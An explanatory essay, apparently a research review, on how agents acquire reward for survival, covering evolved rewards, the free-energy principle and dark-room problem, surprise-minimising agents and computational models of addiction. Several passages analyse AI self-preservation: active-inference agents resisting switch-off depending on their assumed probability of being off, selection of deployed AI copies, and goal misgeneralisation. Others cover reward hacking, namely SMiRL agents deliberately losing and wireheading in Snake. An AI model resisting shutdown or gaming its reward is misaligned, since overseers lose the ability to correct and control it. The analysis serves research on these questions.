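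A simulated bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and averaged about one worm in 10,000 steps, while one that moved at random ate about 60. With the best reward, which gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions not taken recently in the current position, the bird ate about 409. Potential-based shaping would not have solved the problem, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and under this bird's faulty model that policy was to stay stuck.

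Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a well-chosen internal reward can make up for an agent's limitations. An agent that understood its world perfectly would not need this help. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that such an agent would do best by maximising only its number of descendants. An agent without that understanding benefits from valuing eating and sex as well.

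### Robots that exchange programs

Kenji Doya, Eiji Uchibe, Stefan Elfwing and their colleagues studied survival and reproduction together in small robots called Cyber Rodents. Doya describes self-preservation and self-reproduction as constraints on the robots. To survive, a Cyber Rodent has to drive to battery packs and recharge from them. To reproduce, it exchanges "genes" (programs or data) with another robot over an infrared link.

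MIT Technology Review's *I, Rodent* describes a Cyber Rodent that sat still while others looked for batteries. Doya called it lazy because it spent no energy to get a reward, and the article adds that it probably wouldn't last long. Selection can remove such a robot even if its reward function does not penalise sitting still.

In 2011, Elfwing and colleagues evolved rewards that helped robots survive and reproduce, according to *Adaptive Systems Group*, the page of Doya's research group at OIST in Okinawa. Uchibe and Doya also evolved rewards, but according to Singh and colleagues they kept some fixed rewards as constraints on what the robots could learn. These constraints keep certain requirements outside the goal the agent maximises, as does the hard constraint on a recharging robot's battery.

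The researchers did much of this work in simulation because running hundreds of generations on real robots was impractical. In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, simulated Cyber Rodents lived for 288 seconds and met in groups of four, with 4 to 16 energy sources. Through reinforcement learning, they learned to forage, wait for a partner and mate, while evolution set the five numbers that determined when each robot performed each behavior.

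Selection can also produce a homeostatic reward. In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents* (2005), Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues simulated agents with one or two internal variables that fell over time. Each action raised a variable, lowered it or left it unchanged, and fitness measured how well the agent reached and held the target level. Some agents inherited a reward for each change in level and learned which actions to take. Others inherited the value of each action directly and did not learn.

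In a constant world with one variable, agents with inherited rewards and agents with inherited action values could both reach the maximum score. Damoulas and colleagues then reversed the effect of every action in each generation, and only the agents with inherited rewards adapted. Even when the reversals came 600 generations apart, the fitness of the agents with inherited action values dropped suddenly each time. A reversal changed which actions raised the variable's level, but a higher level was still better. An inherited reward is therefore useful in a changing world as long as what it rewards remains good for the agent.

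### Fear of predators and attraction to pitfalls

Two recent studies by Kanagawa and Doya select agents through births and deaths, without a separate fitness score. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) evolves the reward functions of agents that need energy to live longer and have more children. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) adds predators.

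The prey's reward is a weighted sum of four terms, for eating, moving, being near other prey and being near a predator. Each prey inherits the four weights, with small random changes, but has to learn its behaviour from scratch. It may die at any time, and the risk is much higher when its energy is low. The reward includes no penalty for death. As Kanagawa and Doya put it, "individuals cannot learn from death", so any fear of predators has to be inborn.

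In all five runs, each lasting about 500 prey generations, prey evolved a positive reward weight for eating. But the same selection pressure can also favour quite different rewards. In three runs, most prey evolved a negative weight for predators, which amounts to fear. In the other two, most prey were attracted to predators and strongly attracted to each other, perhaps because staying in a group protected them. One run contained both a lineage that grouped together and one that fled, and the fleeing lineage eventually became larger.

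When predators had wide mouths and could catch prey easily, their reward weight for eating often became negative. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint kept the predators from running out of prey. In a run where the predators died out, their weight for eating had been high just before the prey population collapsed.

In another experiment, fixed pitfalls replaced the predators. An agent lost 10 units of energy when it hit a pitfall, as much as it gained from ten pieces of food. But in all five runs that avoided extinction, the agents evolved a positive weight for being near pitfalls, and many died close to them. Food had collected around the pitfalls, so agents that approached could eat but risked hitting one.

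Suppose an agent finds 30 pieces of food in 1,000 steps near the pitfalls and 10 elsewhere. Staying near the pitfalls gives it more energy as long as it hits fewer than two in that time. But its reward counts the food and not the energy it loses, so it has no direct reason to leave when it hits pitfalls too often.

### Do evolved rewards contain survival?

The evolved rewards in these studies contain proxies for survival and reproduction, such as food, water, company and distance from predators. None rewards an agent simply for being alive, but this is limited evidence about what selection favors because most of the experiments could not have produced such a reward. Singh and colleagues' candidate rewards in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment depended only on hunger and thirst. In the new version of Ackley and Littman's world, the evaluation network has a constant input that could have acted as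 an alive bonus, but the reward is the difference between successive evaluations, so the constant cancels out. The reward function for Kanagawa and Doya's prey had no weight for staying alive.

The prey's weight for movement comes closest to an alive bonus. It was positive in every run, so a prey that keeps moving earns a little reward on every step, even where there is no food.

The Hungry-Thirsty agent gains from continuing only while it can eat often enough. Without discounting, an agent that is never thirsty needs a meal about once every 51 steps for its rewards to outweigh the penalties for hunger. If the food disappeared for good, the agent's total reward would be higher if it were switched off than if it continued.

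Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, searched a much larger space of reward functions, which language models wrote as computer programs. These programs could in principle include an alive bonus. A program survived if the policy trained on it scored higher on it than random behaviour and every other policy in the population. The resulting behaviours included a simulated cheetah running backwards. Selection favoured rewards that an agent could learn to earn, whether or not the agent stayed alive, so a reward for falling over could have survived if the policy trained on it was the best at falling.

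A designer can also write the survival of genes into the reward by hand. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a reward for each related set of genes still alive, weighted by its similarity to the agent's own. Agents with identical genes count only once. An agent with an identical living copy therefore adds nothing to the total by staying alive, even though the survival of its genes has terminal value for it.

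### When the proxy and fitness separate

A proxy works only while it remains linked to fitness. If food were no longer concentrated around the pitfalls, agents that inherited the attraction would still approach the pitfalls and collide with them as often, but they would find no extra food. Selection would remove the attraction only after enough of these agents had died or failed to reproduce. Kanagawa and Doya mention, as a natural example, Darwin's observation that Galápagos finches, which had evolved without predators, were not afraid of people.

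A reward that differs from fitness can still help an agent survive. In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, agents could get food only by opening boxes, and the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each agent's life. The best reward function penalised the sight of an opening box less than most other sights, so the agents practised opening boxes for 10,000 steps without any gain in fitness and were ready when the food appeared. If food had never appeared, the same reward function would have kept them opening empty boxes.

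In *Continuously Evolving Rewards in an Open-Ended Environment* (2025), agents adjusted their reward functions during their lives as they learned, without intervention from the experimenters. A population gave up a behaviour that was rewarded at first but turned out to be harmful.

People are the usual example of this separation. Evolution favoured those who left more descendants, and people came to want food and sex. Contraception now lets them have sex without having children, and most do not think they have failed to achieve their goal. Writers on AI safety use this as an analogy for a trained system whose goal differs from its training objective. For example, a can-collecting robot trained only in offices where the cans stand beside red bins may learn to look for red bins instead of cans. The two goals score equally well as long as the cans and bins stay together.

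Kanagawa and Doya's prey went through hundreds of generations of selection for survival and reproduction without acquiring a reward for either. By analogy, if developers keep the AI systems that perform well and retire the rest, the remaining systems will not necessarily value their own survival. They may value whatever kept them in use, and protect themselves only when doing so helps them achieve it.

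The analogy with ordinary training has limits. In these experiments, evolution changes a reward function and the agent then learns from it, whereas ordinary training changes the system's behaviour directly, using a reward or other objective that the designer has chosen. The experimenters also know what their agents' rewards are, because they built a place for them in the program. A trained neural network may not contain a separate goal, and if it does, researchers have to find it.

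Training also gives far more feedback than evolution, which gets one result per life, so it can correct a bad proxy sooner, though only in situations that the training covers. Unlike evolution, developers can anticipate a failure and add a situation that would expose it, such as an office with no red bins. Language models can also pick up self-preservation from text written by people, who already value their lives.

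The comparison becomes more direct when selection acts on many copies of an AI agent. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a family of deployed copies that all face the same situation at once. Suppose people reward action A in 70% of rounds and action B in the rest, discard every copy that chose the wrong action, and duplicate the rest. A single copy has the best chance of surviving if it always chooses A. But if every copy does this, the family dies out the first time people reward B. The family grows fastest in the long run if 70% of its copies choose A and 30% choose B, which lowers the average copy's chance of surviving a round from 70% to 58%.

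## Minimising surprise and the dark-room problem

Selection tends to give agents rewards for food or company, and rarely for survival itself. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle starts from survival instead. It treats everything an organism does, from seeing to eating, as a way of staying in the states its kind normally occupies.

### From staying alive to low surprise

A fish that survives spends nearly all its time in water. From a long enough record of its states, an observer could assign each one a probability, high for water and low for dry land. Surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln p, so a fish on land is in a surprising state whether or not it feels surprised. An animal that keeps its average surprise low stays within a narrow set of states, and Friston holds that every organism that persists does this.

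An agent usually cannot calculate its own surprise, because any sensation has many possible causes and it would have to add up the probabilities over all of them. Free energy is a substitute that it can calculate. (This is a quantity from information theory, not the free energy of chemistry.) If o is what the agent observes, s is the hidden cause and q(s) is the agent's belief about the cause, *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula as

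F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The first term measures how far the agent's belief is from the best belief it could hold on the evidence. This term is never negative, so free energy is never lower than the second term, surprise. The formula can also be rearranged to use only the agent's belief and its model of the world, both of which the agent has.

Suppose half the places an animal visits contain food. It notices a certain smell in 80% of the places with food and 20% of those without. The smell has a probability of 0.5 overall, so its surprise is 0.69. If the animal ignores the smell and still believes there is a 50% chance of food, its free energy is 0.92. Raising its belief to 80%, as the evidence warrants, lowers free energy to 0.69. To reduce it further, the animal must act, moving somewhere that gives it sensations that are more likely under its model. Active inference is the theory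 that perception and action both work by reducing free energy.

In statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability it assigns to the data, so low surprise means strong evidence. If the model describes a creature that eats regularly, each meal is evidence that the creature still exists as described. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy calls this self-evidencing, which *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) defines as optimising the evidence for one's own existence.

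### Drive as surprise

Keramati and Gutkin linked this theory to homeostatic reward. They assumed that an organism occupies each internal state with a probability proportional to e^(−D), where D is the drive. Surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it equals drive plus a constant. For example, if the only possible states have drives of 0, 1 and 2, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their surprises are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41.

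Keramati and Gutkin call drive and surprise equivalent. This is true when the reward is the fall in drive, because the constant difference between drive and surprise cancels. If the reward depends on the current level instead, the constant remains, and an agent at its set point would receive −0.41 per step using surprise, compared with 0 using drive. The agent using surprise would therefore do better switched off if being off gave a reward of 0.

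### Why leave a dark room?

Nothing changes in a quiet, dark room, so everything there is easy to predict. An agent that only minimises surprise should apparently find such a room and stay there, but animals do not do this. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate over this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

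Friston, the physicist, replies that the objection confuses surprise with the variability of the agent's sensations. A dark room minimises that variability, but surprise also depends on what the agent's model predicts. A creature that expects food, light and movement finds the room surprising and leaves, while an animal that has evolved to live in caves stays. Some of these expectations are innate, and *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples.

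Suppose an agent's model gives "fed" a probability of 0.9 and "starved" a probability of 0.1. The surprise is then 0.11 for being fed and 2.30 for starving. Ten steps of starving in the dark add up to a surprise of 23, compared with 1.1 for ten steps of being fed, so the agent has a strong reason to leave and look for food.

The reply works only if those probabilities stay fixed in the model. If the agent learns them from its own experience and has starved on 99 of its last 100 steps, "starved" has a probability of 0.99 and a surprise of 0.01, while a meal would have a surprise of 4.61. The philosopher Colin Klein makes the same point about lying in the dark, where hunger is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

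Thornton, the information theorist, objects that what an agent does to minimise surprise depends entirely on its model. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise and all see a pink blob. The first crashes into a barrier while trying to see the blob's edge more sharply. The second finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. The third prefers checked patterns and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises an elephant and flees. Friston answers that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it.

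### Do the expectations do all the explaining?

In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) argue that Friston's reply is either false or empty. People may have no predictions about how long they stay in dark rooms. If the theory assumes they do anyway, it can explain any behaviour by assuming a matching prediction. For example, it could explain dancing by assuming that people predict they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as having no explanatory force.

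They also point out that an agent can correct a wrong prediction in two ways. A thirsty agent that predicts it will drink can find water, or it can stop predicting that it will drink, which may be easier. A theorist could rule out the second option by making the prediction impossible to revise, but people who fast or go on hunger strike seem to revise it.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that an agent holds some predictions with more confidence, or precision, than others. It acts to fulfil a very precise prediction and revises a less precise one. The body's expectation of adequate glucose is innate and very precise, so it persists through a famine and makes the animal search for food. A hunger striker's political commitment temporarily has higher precision than hunger.

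Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue instead, in *Curious Inferences*, that an agent minimising free energy over the long term has to be curious, because what it learns outside the room will make later events less surprising. They add that the free-energy principle is a framework for producing testable models, not a testable hypothesis itself.

In their second paper, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room. This "Homeostatic Room" meets every bodily need, yet few people would stay in it. They also argue that a prediction counts as optimistic only if the agent wants it to come true, so the theory still depends on the desires it was supposed to replace. Finally, they argue that if people act to fulfil their predictions, doing so should sometimes harm them. Someone who predicts drinking too much tonight should then drink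 more, but people in this position often take less cash with them.

Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, raises a problem that matters more for survival. An agent that learns only how wrong its last guess was may need many guesses to find the right answer and may not have time for them when a lion is approaching.

Sun and Firestone's criticism is strong against a theory that claims to explain everything people do. It matters less to an engineer, who has to specify what a machine should seek anyway and can do so by choosing the machine's expectations. But it implies that a machine that minimises surprise will protect itself only if those expectations, or its environment, favour staying alive.

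### The probability of being off

To see how much depends on the expectations, add an "off" state to the model and keep "fed" nine times as likely as "starved". The table shows the surprise of each state for three probabilities of being off:

| Probability of "off" | Surprise when fed | Surprise when starved | Surprise when off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 6.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 2.53 | 1.61 |
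| 0.5 | 0.80 | 3.00 | 0.69 |

Suppose the agent counts the surprise of being off on every step that it stays off. If the probability it assigns to being off is 0.001, it resists being switched off even if it will starve. At 0.2, it resists if it expects to be fed, but if it expects to starve, it prefers to be off. At 0.5, being off is the least surprising state, so the agent switches itself off if it can.

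A designer might also omit the "off" state from the agent's model and count surprise only until the agent stops. The agent then minimises its total surprise by stopping immediately, like the agent beside the ledge that lost 1 per step.

The agent cannot learn the right probability from experience, because it records nothing while it is off. The designer therefore has to supply that probability, and may do so unknowingly through how the software handles the end of an episode.

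### Rewarding an agent for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that minimise surprise and have no built-in expectations about food or danger. The reward for each step is

r = ln p(s)

where s is the present state and p is a probability model fitted to the states the agent has already seen in the same episode. In Tetris, the model records how often each square of the board has been filled. If a square has been empty 90% of the time, finding it empty contributes −0.11 to the reward and finding it filled contributes −2.30. The agent also receives the model's current probabilities, so it can plan for how its own actions will change them.

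With this reward alone, the agent learned to play a small version of Tetris almost perfectly, with no deaths, and did as well as an agent penalised for losing. It learned to avoid fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, to jump forward on a treadmill carrying it backwards, and to stay on a pedestal while boxes hit it. Agents rewarded for novelty instead built ever more varied piles of blocks in Tetris and, in the humanoid cliff task, jumped off the edge.

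An agent may also accept some surprise now to avoid more later. In a haunted-house game, enemies chased the agent, and the doors to a safe room were in different places each time. The agent learned to search for the doors, although the search took it through unfamiliar states. It found the safe room only when it was given an extra reward for exploring.

### Agents that tried to lose

These results depend on changes to the training that Berseth and colleagues describe in an appendix. In Doom, the agents at first ended each episode as soon as they could, which returned them to a familiar starting state. The researchers had to make the player invulnerable by turning on "god mode". In Tetris, the agents quickly stacked their pieces in a single tower and lost. The researchers then made the board reset after a loss without ending the episode or erasing the record of past states, and the agents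 learned to clear rows.

The agent's early losses in Tetris resemble the termination bias in imitation learning, because a log-probability reward is never positive. Its later good play is therefore evidence that it preferred orderly boards, not that it preferred to keep playing.

For continuous quantities such as speed, the sign of the reward can depend on the units. The model for the humanoid is a bell curve, and Berseth and colleagues' formula gives a reward of −ln σ, where σ is the standard deviation, for each measurement that is exactly average. If σ for a leg's speed is 0.1 metres per second, the reward is +2.3. In millimetres per second, σ is 100 and the reward is −4.6. Changing the units could therefore turn a bonus for continuing into a penalty.

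The humanoid's balance does not seem to come only from such a bonus. When Berseth and colleagues made every episode the same length, so that falling could not end it early, the agents still learned to fall less often on the cliff and the pedestal, though the treadmill was harder.

### Unstable worlds and calm ones

In Tetris, new pieces arrive whatever the agent does, and keeping the board orderly takes skill. Berseth and colleagues estimated the entropy, or average surprise, that different agents experienced as 17.1 for random play, 18.6 for an agent that sought novelty and 5.2 for one that minimised surprise. In the Atari game Berzerk, the corresponding figures were 180.0, 197.2 and 177.1. Minimising surprise there reduced entropy only slightly compared with random play, so the agent had little reason to learn anything.

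In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) reproduced the dark-room problem in simulation. In a maze where nothing else moved, an agent that minimised surprise stood still. In a field of butterflies flying at random, the same kind of agent caught them, since each catch left one fewer thing moving. An agent that maximised surprise reached the goal of the maze but avoided the butterflies.

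One proposed remedy is an agent that chooses at the start of each episode whether to minimise or maximise surprise. It learns which aim moves entropy further from the level that random actions produce. If that level is 10, and minimising surprise brings entropy to 4 while maximising it brings entropy to 12, the changes are 60% and 20%, so the agent minimises. This agent found the goal of the maze, survived in Tetris, and caught more than half the butterflies on a large map. On a small map, where even random movement caught most of them, it chose to maximise surprise instead. In Seaquest and Space Invaders, controlling entropy had little to do with scoring well.

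Letting the agent choose between minimising and maximising surprise gets it out of the dark room, but weakens any link with survival. The agent might avoid losing in one game because losing is surprising, and seek out danger in another for the same reason.

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) gives one agent two policies that take turns acting. The Explore policy is trained to put the agent in situations that surprise the Control policy as much as possible, and the Control policy is trained to restore order. In one example, Control learns to pick up a key and lock a door so that Explore cannot take the agent into a room full of randomly moving objects. Agents trained this way explored better than those trained with earlier methods, and also did better when transferred to Atari games and Doom. Hugessen and colleagues note that this kind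 of contest can make training unstable.

Berseth and colleagues also tried adding a reward for novelty, which helped their humanoid stay on the treadmill longer. In another experiment, they started the agent's model with states they chose. An agent whose model began with a picture of a checkerboard arranged its Tetris pieces in that pattern. A walking agent learned faster and fell less often when its model began with recordings of walking.

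Starting the model this way puts Friston's reply into practice, because the agent now expects things it has never experienced. It also supports Sun and Firestone's argument, since the picture the researchers supplied explains the checkerboard.

### Agents with fixed preferences

Friston presents the free-energy principle as physics, but AI researchers who use it give an agent free energy as an explicit target to minimise, as *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) points out. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* explains that without preferences, this target leads only to accurate beliefs. Designers therefore add a probability distribution over what the agent should observe. The agent then chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

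G = expected surprise under its preferences − expected information gain

Suppose the agent that expects to be fed with a probability of 0.9 is in a dark room without food, and one of two places outside has food, with equal probability. If it stays, it will starve and learn nothing, so G is 2.30. If it tries one of the places, its expected surprise is 1.20, but it will also find out which place has the food. This information gain of ln 2, or 0.69, lowers G to 0.51, so the agent leaves. In a Homeostatic Room that is certain to feed it, G for staying is only 0.11, so with these numbers Sun and Firestone are right that the agent would stay.

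According to *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), the "survival instinct" of such an agent comes from its preferences, which penalise any departure from its set points. The paper contrasts this with agents that try to keep as many futures open as possible. In a simple simulation, death is a single unchanging state, so these agents avoid it, much like Ringstrom's control-seeking agent. In a more realistic model, death breaks down the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, which increases entropy. An agent that maximises entropy should then be drawn to death, unless its design already distinguishes the agent from its environment.

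*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) attributes self-preservation to curiosity and the pursuit of control over future states. An agent with these motives would protect itself to keep learning and acting, so survival would be an instrumental goal. According to the paper, nobody has a precise list of the instrumental goals that such a theory should explain.

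### Mortal computation

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed mortal computation, in which what a program has learned cannot be separated from the hardware it learned on. The knowledge is lost when the hardware fails, whereas people can copy ordinary software to another machine and run it there. The main attraction of mortal computation is that it could save energy. Ororbia and Friston report that moving data between memory and processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic, and a mortal computer would avoid that transfer by calculating inside its memory.

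Ororbia and Friston go further and argue that intelligent behaviour is linked to persisting in an environment that could end the agent's existence. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Ororbia calls for processing that is oriented towards survival and dependent on its hardware. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) similarly argues that an agent that must continually maintain itself will be forced to act in ways that make a loss of integrity less likely.

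However, an agent that can die has no reason to avoid dying unless a designer gives it the aim of survival. The designer could add that aim just as easily to software that runs on any computer.

Mortality can still strengthen an instrumental reason to survive. Suppose two robots want an office cleared of cans and do not care which robot clears it. One runs ordinary software, so if it is destroyed, its owner can load a copy into a new body and the work continues. The other is a mortal computer. If it is destroyed, its skill is lost and a replacement has to learn the job from the beginning, so it has more reason to protect itself. It does not necessarily have more reason to avoid being switched off, because Ororbia and Friston's example of mortal hardware, a chip made of memristors, could keep what it has learned while the power is off.

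### A goal, a belief or a description

The free-energy principle by itself only describes whatever persists, so it gives an agent no reason to act. Friston calls it "just a characterization of biological systems that exist" and accepts that it is a tautology in the same sense as natural selection. Whether a system literally calculates free energy is a separate question, which can be settled for an artificial agent by reading its code but is disputed for organisms. *A Matter of Time* (2026) rejects the strong view that organisms do, and argues that their internal computations are real but have biological meaning only as part of a body that maintains itself.

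Berseth and colleagues' code rewards agents for familiarity. Survival has instrumental value for these agents in worlds where dying leads to unfamiliar states, but its value was negative when dying restarted the game.

An active-inference agent with a fixed probability of 0.001 for being off is penalised 6.8 more per step for being off than for staying on, even if it has nothing left to learn and will be fed for as long as it runs. No evidence can change that probability, and the agent acts to keep its time off that rare. Survival is therefore effectively a terminal value for this agent, even if its designers call the probability a belief.

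A belief that the agent could revise would have a different effect. If someone told the agent that it would be switched off at six o'clock, it could raise the probability it assigned to being off then from 0.001 to 0.9. The surprise of being off would fall from 6.91 to 0.11, and the agent would have almost nothing to gain by resisting.

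## Addiction and hijacked internal sensors

A homeostatic agent's reward depends on what it senses about its body, so it can sometimes earn reward by changing what it senses without changing its body. Similarly, a thirsty agent that minimises surprise can stop expecting to drink instead of finding water.

### When taste misleads

In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a meal changes the agent's internal state H by an amount K, which the agent estimates from taste and smell as K̂. The body then changes by the true amount, while the reward depends on the estimate:

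new state = H + K

reward = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The paper's proof that seeking reward keeps an agent near its set point holds only if the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. Its example of something that biases the estimate is saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories.

Suppose the drive D is the square of the deficit, and an agent is 3 units short of food. Each sip of saccharin tastes like one unit of food but leaves the deficit unchanged, so every sip earns a reward of 9 − 4 = 5. Units of real food earn 5, then 3, then 1, and then nothing. If the agent gets no hungrier and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the food is worth about 8.5 and an endless supply of saccharin is worth 50. With accurate estimates, the agent could never earn more than its starting drive of 9. The error therefore gives it a strong reason to keep drinking saccharin, and also a reason to refuse a real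 meal, because saccharin earns nothing once the hunger has gone.

An agent that learns its estimates can correct such an error. Yoshida and colleagues note that the link between a food's taste and its effect may be innate or learned from mistakes. A 2012 study by Beeler and colleagues found that taste without nutrition does not keep food rewarding for long, as one of the journal's referees pointed out to Keramati and Gutkin.

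Underestimating how much water will relieve thirst does less harm than overestimating it. David McFarland found that thirsty animals stopped working for water after the same total amount, however it was split between the mouth and a tube into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent takes longer to reach the right total when it tastes only half its water, but it still stops there because it senses its thirst correctly.

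Before *eLife* published the theory, an editor the journal had consulted objected that people overeat and take drugs, neither of which keeps the body in balance. Keramati and Gutkin replied by adding a simulation of overeating and left drugs to a later paper. In the simulation, very palatable food earns an extra reward T, whatever the agent's needs. When the drive is the square of the deviation from the set point and each bite supplies K units, T has the same effect on the reward for eating as raising the set point by T/(2K), or as making the agent feel hungrier than it is by that amount. If T is 4 and each bite supplies 1 unit, the agent eats until it is 2 units over its set point. If each bite supplies 2 units, it goes over by only 1, so the overshoot is largest for tasty food that supplies little per bite.

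### A learning signal that never reaches zero

The neuroscientist David Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, put the fault in the learning process. In temporal-difference learning, the agent keeps an estimate V of the return it can expect from each state. After each step it calculates an error,

δ = γ[R + V(new state)] − V(old state)

and moves its estimate for the old state by a fraction of δ. Once its predictions are right, δ is zero and learning stops. Many neuroscientists think that short bursts of dopamine carry this error signal in the brain. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so Redish assumed that it adds an amount D to the error however well the animal has predicted the reward:

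δ = the larger of (usual error + D) and D

The second half of this rule is essential. If the drug only added D, it would act like a slightly bigger reward, and the agent would learn to expect it. If the drug's ordinary reward is 1 and D is 0.025, as in Redish's simulations, then without discounting the agent's estimate would rise to 1.025 and stay there. With the floor, δ never falls below 0.025, so the estimate keeps rising. If the agent moves its estimate by a tenth of the error each time, every further dose adds 0.0025, and after 400 more doses the estimate has doubled to 2. An agent that once preferred a rival reward of 1.5 would prefer the drug after about 200 doses.

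Redish's simulated agents chose the drug more often as they gained experience with it, though they would still choose an alternative reward if it was large enough. Raising the cost of the drug reduced its use about half as much as the same increase reduced the use of natural rewards. The model also implies that dopamine should rise both at a cue for cocaine and at the cocaine, whereas for a natural reward the response moves from the reward to the cue. Phillips and colleagues had found this double response in rats in 2003.

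Another prediction of Redish's model conflicts with experimental evidence. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light that later appears with the tone, because the food is no surprise. This is called blocking. Under Redish's rule cocaine is always a surprise, so blocking should not occur with cocaine. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), which extends Redish's model with a rising threshold for reward, predicts that it does occur. Panlilio and colleagues had already found blocking in 2007 in rats that gave themselves cocaine.

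The growth in value is also doubtful. Rats will press a lever many times for cocaine, but *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* reports that adding a ten-minute wait after each reward cut this effort to about the level for water sweetened with saccharin. The wait gave the drug's stimulant effect time to wear off, so much of the earlier effort probably came from stimulation rather than how much the rats valued cocaine. Redish thought unlimited growth in value very unlikely, and got similar behaviour from a version of the model in which dopamine's effect shrank by 1% with each dose. The model leaves out tolerance and withdrawal, and Redish conceded that this kind of learning explains relapse poorly, because the value of a lever fades once it stops delivering the drug.

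### A set point that moves

*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) treats faulty learning and disturbed homeostasis as different ways decision-making can fail. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) models disturbed homeostasis. In this model, an internal variable starts below its set point. Cocaine raises the variable, which reduces the drive and so produces reward, but the variable falls again as the drug wears off. Each dose also raises the set point a little, up to a limit, and abstinence slowly lowers it.

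Suppose the variable is at 0 without the drug, the set point is 10 and the drive is the square of the gap between them. A dose of 5 lowers the drive from 100 to 25, for a reward of 75. After long use has raised the set point to 20, the same dose lowers the drive from 400 to 225, for a reward of 175. Staying at the higher set point also takes more of the drug, because the body clears a fixed share of it each hour. If that share is a tenth, maintaining a level of 10 takes 1 unit an hour and maintaining 20 takes 2.

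The model reproduces escalation, the growth in drug use that precedes addiction. Rats that could take cocaine for one hour a day kept their intake low and steady, while those with six hours a day increased theirs until it was 200% higher. In the model, the set point recovers after 23 hours without cocaine but not after 18. In the simulations, the set point's shift during access and its recovery afterward balance at three hours of access a day.

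The model also accounts for how rats respond to punishment. When each dose came with an electric shock, both groups soon took less. After the shocks stopped, the rats with a history of long access returned to their old rate within 45 minutes, but the others were still taking less than before three sessions later. Keramati and colleagues explain that an agent with a raised set point needs the drug enough to try the lever occasionally, so it discovers that the shocks have stopped.

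The model's explanation of relapse assumes that the agent can tell whether it has cocaine in its body. When the lever stops delivering cocaine, the agent learns that pressing is useless, but only in the drug-free state. A single injection puts it back in the state where pressing used to work, and it starts pressing again. In experiments, rats given a large injection waited five to ten minutes before they started pressing. In the model, the delay occurs because the dose takes the agent past its set point, where more cocaine would lower its reward.

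Two predictions of Keramati and Gutkin's theory held up in data from rats. Among 17 rats, those that started taking cocaine at lower doses also reached higher maximum rates, as the theory predicts if they had higher set points. In an experiment with 21 rats, the dose fell without warning to an eighth of its size, and the rats took the next few doses in the predicted quick burst before settling down.

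The model's weakest assumption is that an animal must already be below its set point before it first tries cocaine, since otherwise the drug would not be rewarding. Most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine, so most would need this deficit. Keramati and colleagues suggest that dull cages cause it, and point out that rats housed together in a large enclosure drank much less morphine than rats kept alone. But they admit that nobody can measure the deficit except by the drug-taking it is supposed to explain. One possible cause of the raised set point, a fall in baseline dopamine, was not found in rats whose use had escalated, and a minority of studies found no escalation.

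Even so, the homeostatic model covers more of the evidence than Redish's. The two models also give an engineer different faults to look for. Redish's agent overestimates the reward the drug will bring, whereas the homeostatic agent estimates its reward correctly, but the drug has changed what it needs.

### An addictive item in Snake

An agent is "wireheading" when it gets its reward signal without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The word recalls experiments in the 1950s in which animals electrically stimulated their own brains and ignored many other rewards. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) tried to produce something similar in the video game Snake. The player steers a snake around a grid, which here has 64 squares. Each seed the snake eats earns a reward of 20 and makes it one square longer, and the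 game ends if the snake hits a wall or itself.

Behzadan and colleagues added a "drug" that earned more than seeds but made the snake grow faster. In one version it earned 30 and added four squares, and in another it earned 120 and added eight. In a control version it did nothing. The control agents scored highest. The others ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. The researchers acknowledge that these agents may simply have settled on a mediocre strategy.

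The experiment is weak evidence of addiction because the drug is an ordinary reward that the agent can learn to predict, without Redish's floor on the prediction error. The paper also derives a condition that guarantees addictive behaviour, which for this grid and discount factor requires a drug worth more than 55 seeds. The paper reports that its drug met this condition, but the drug was worth six seeds at most.

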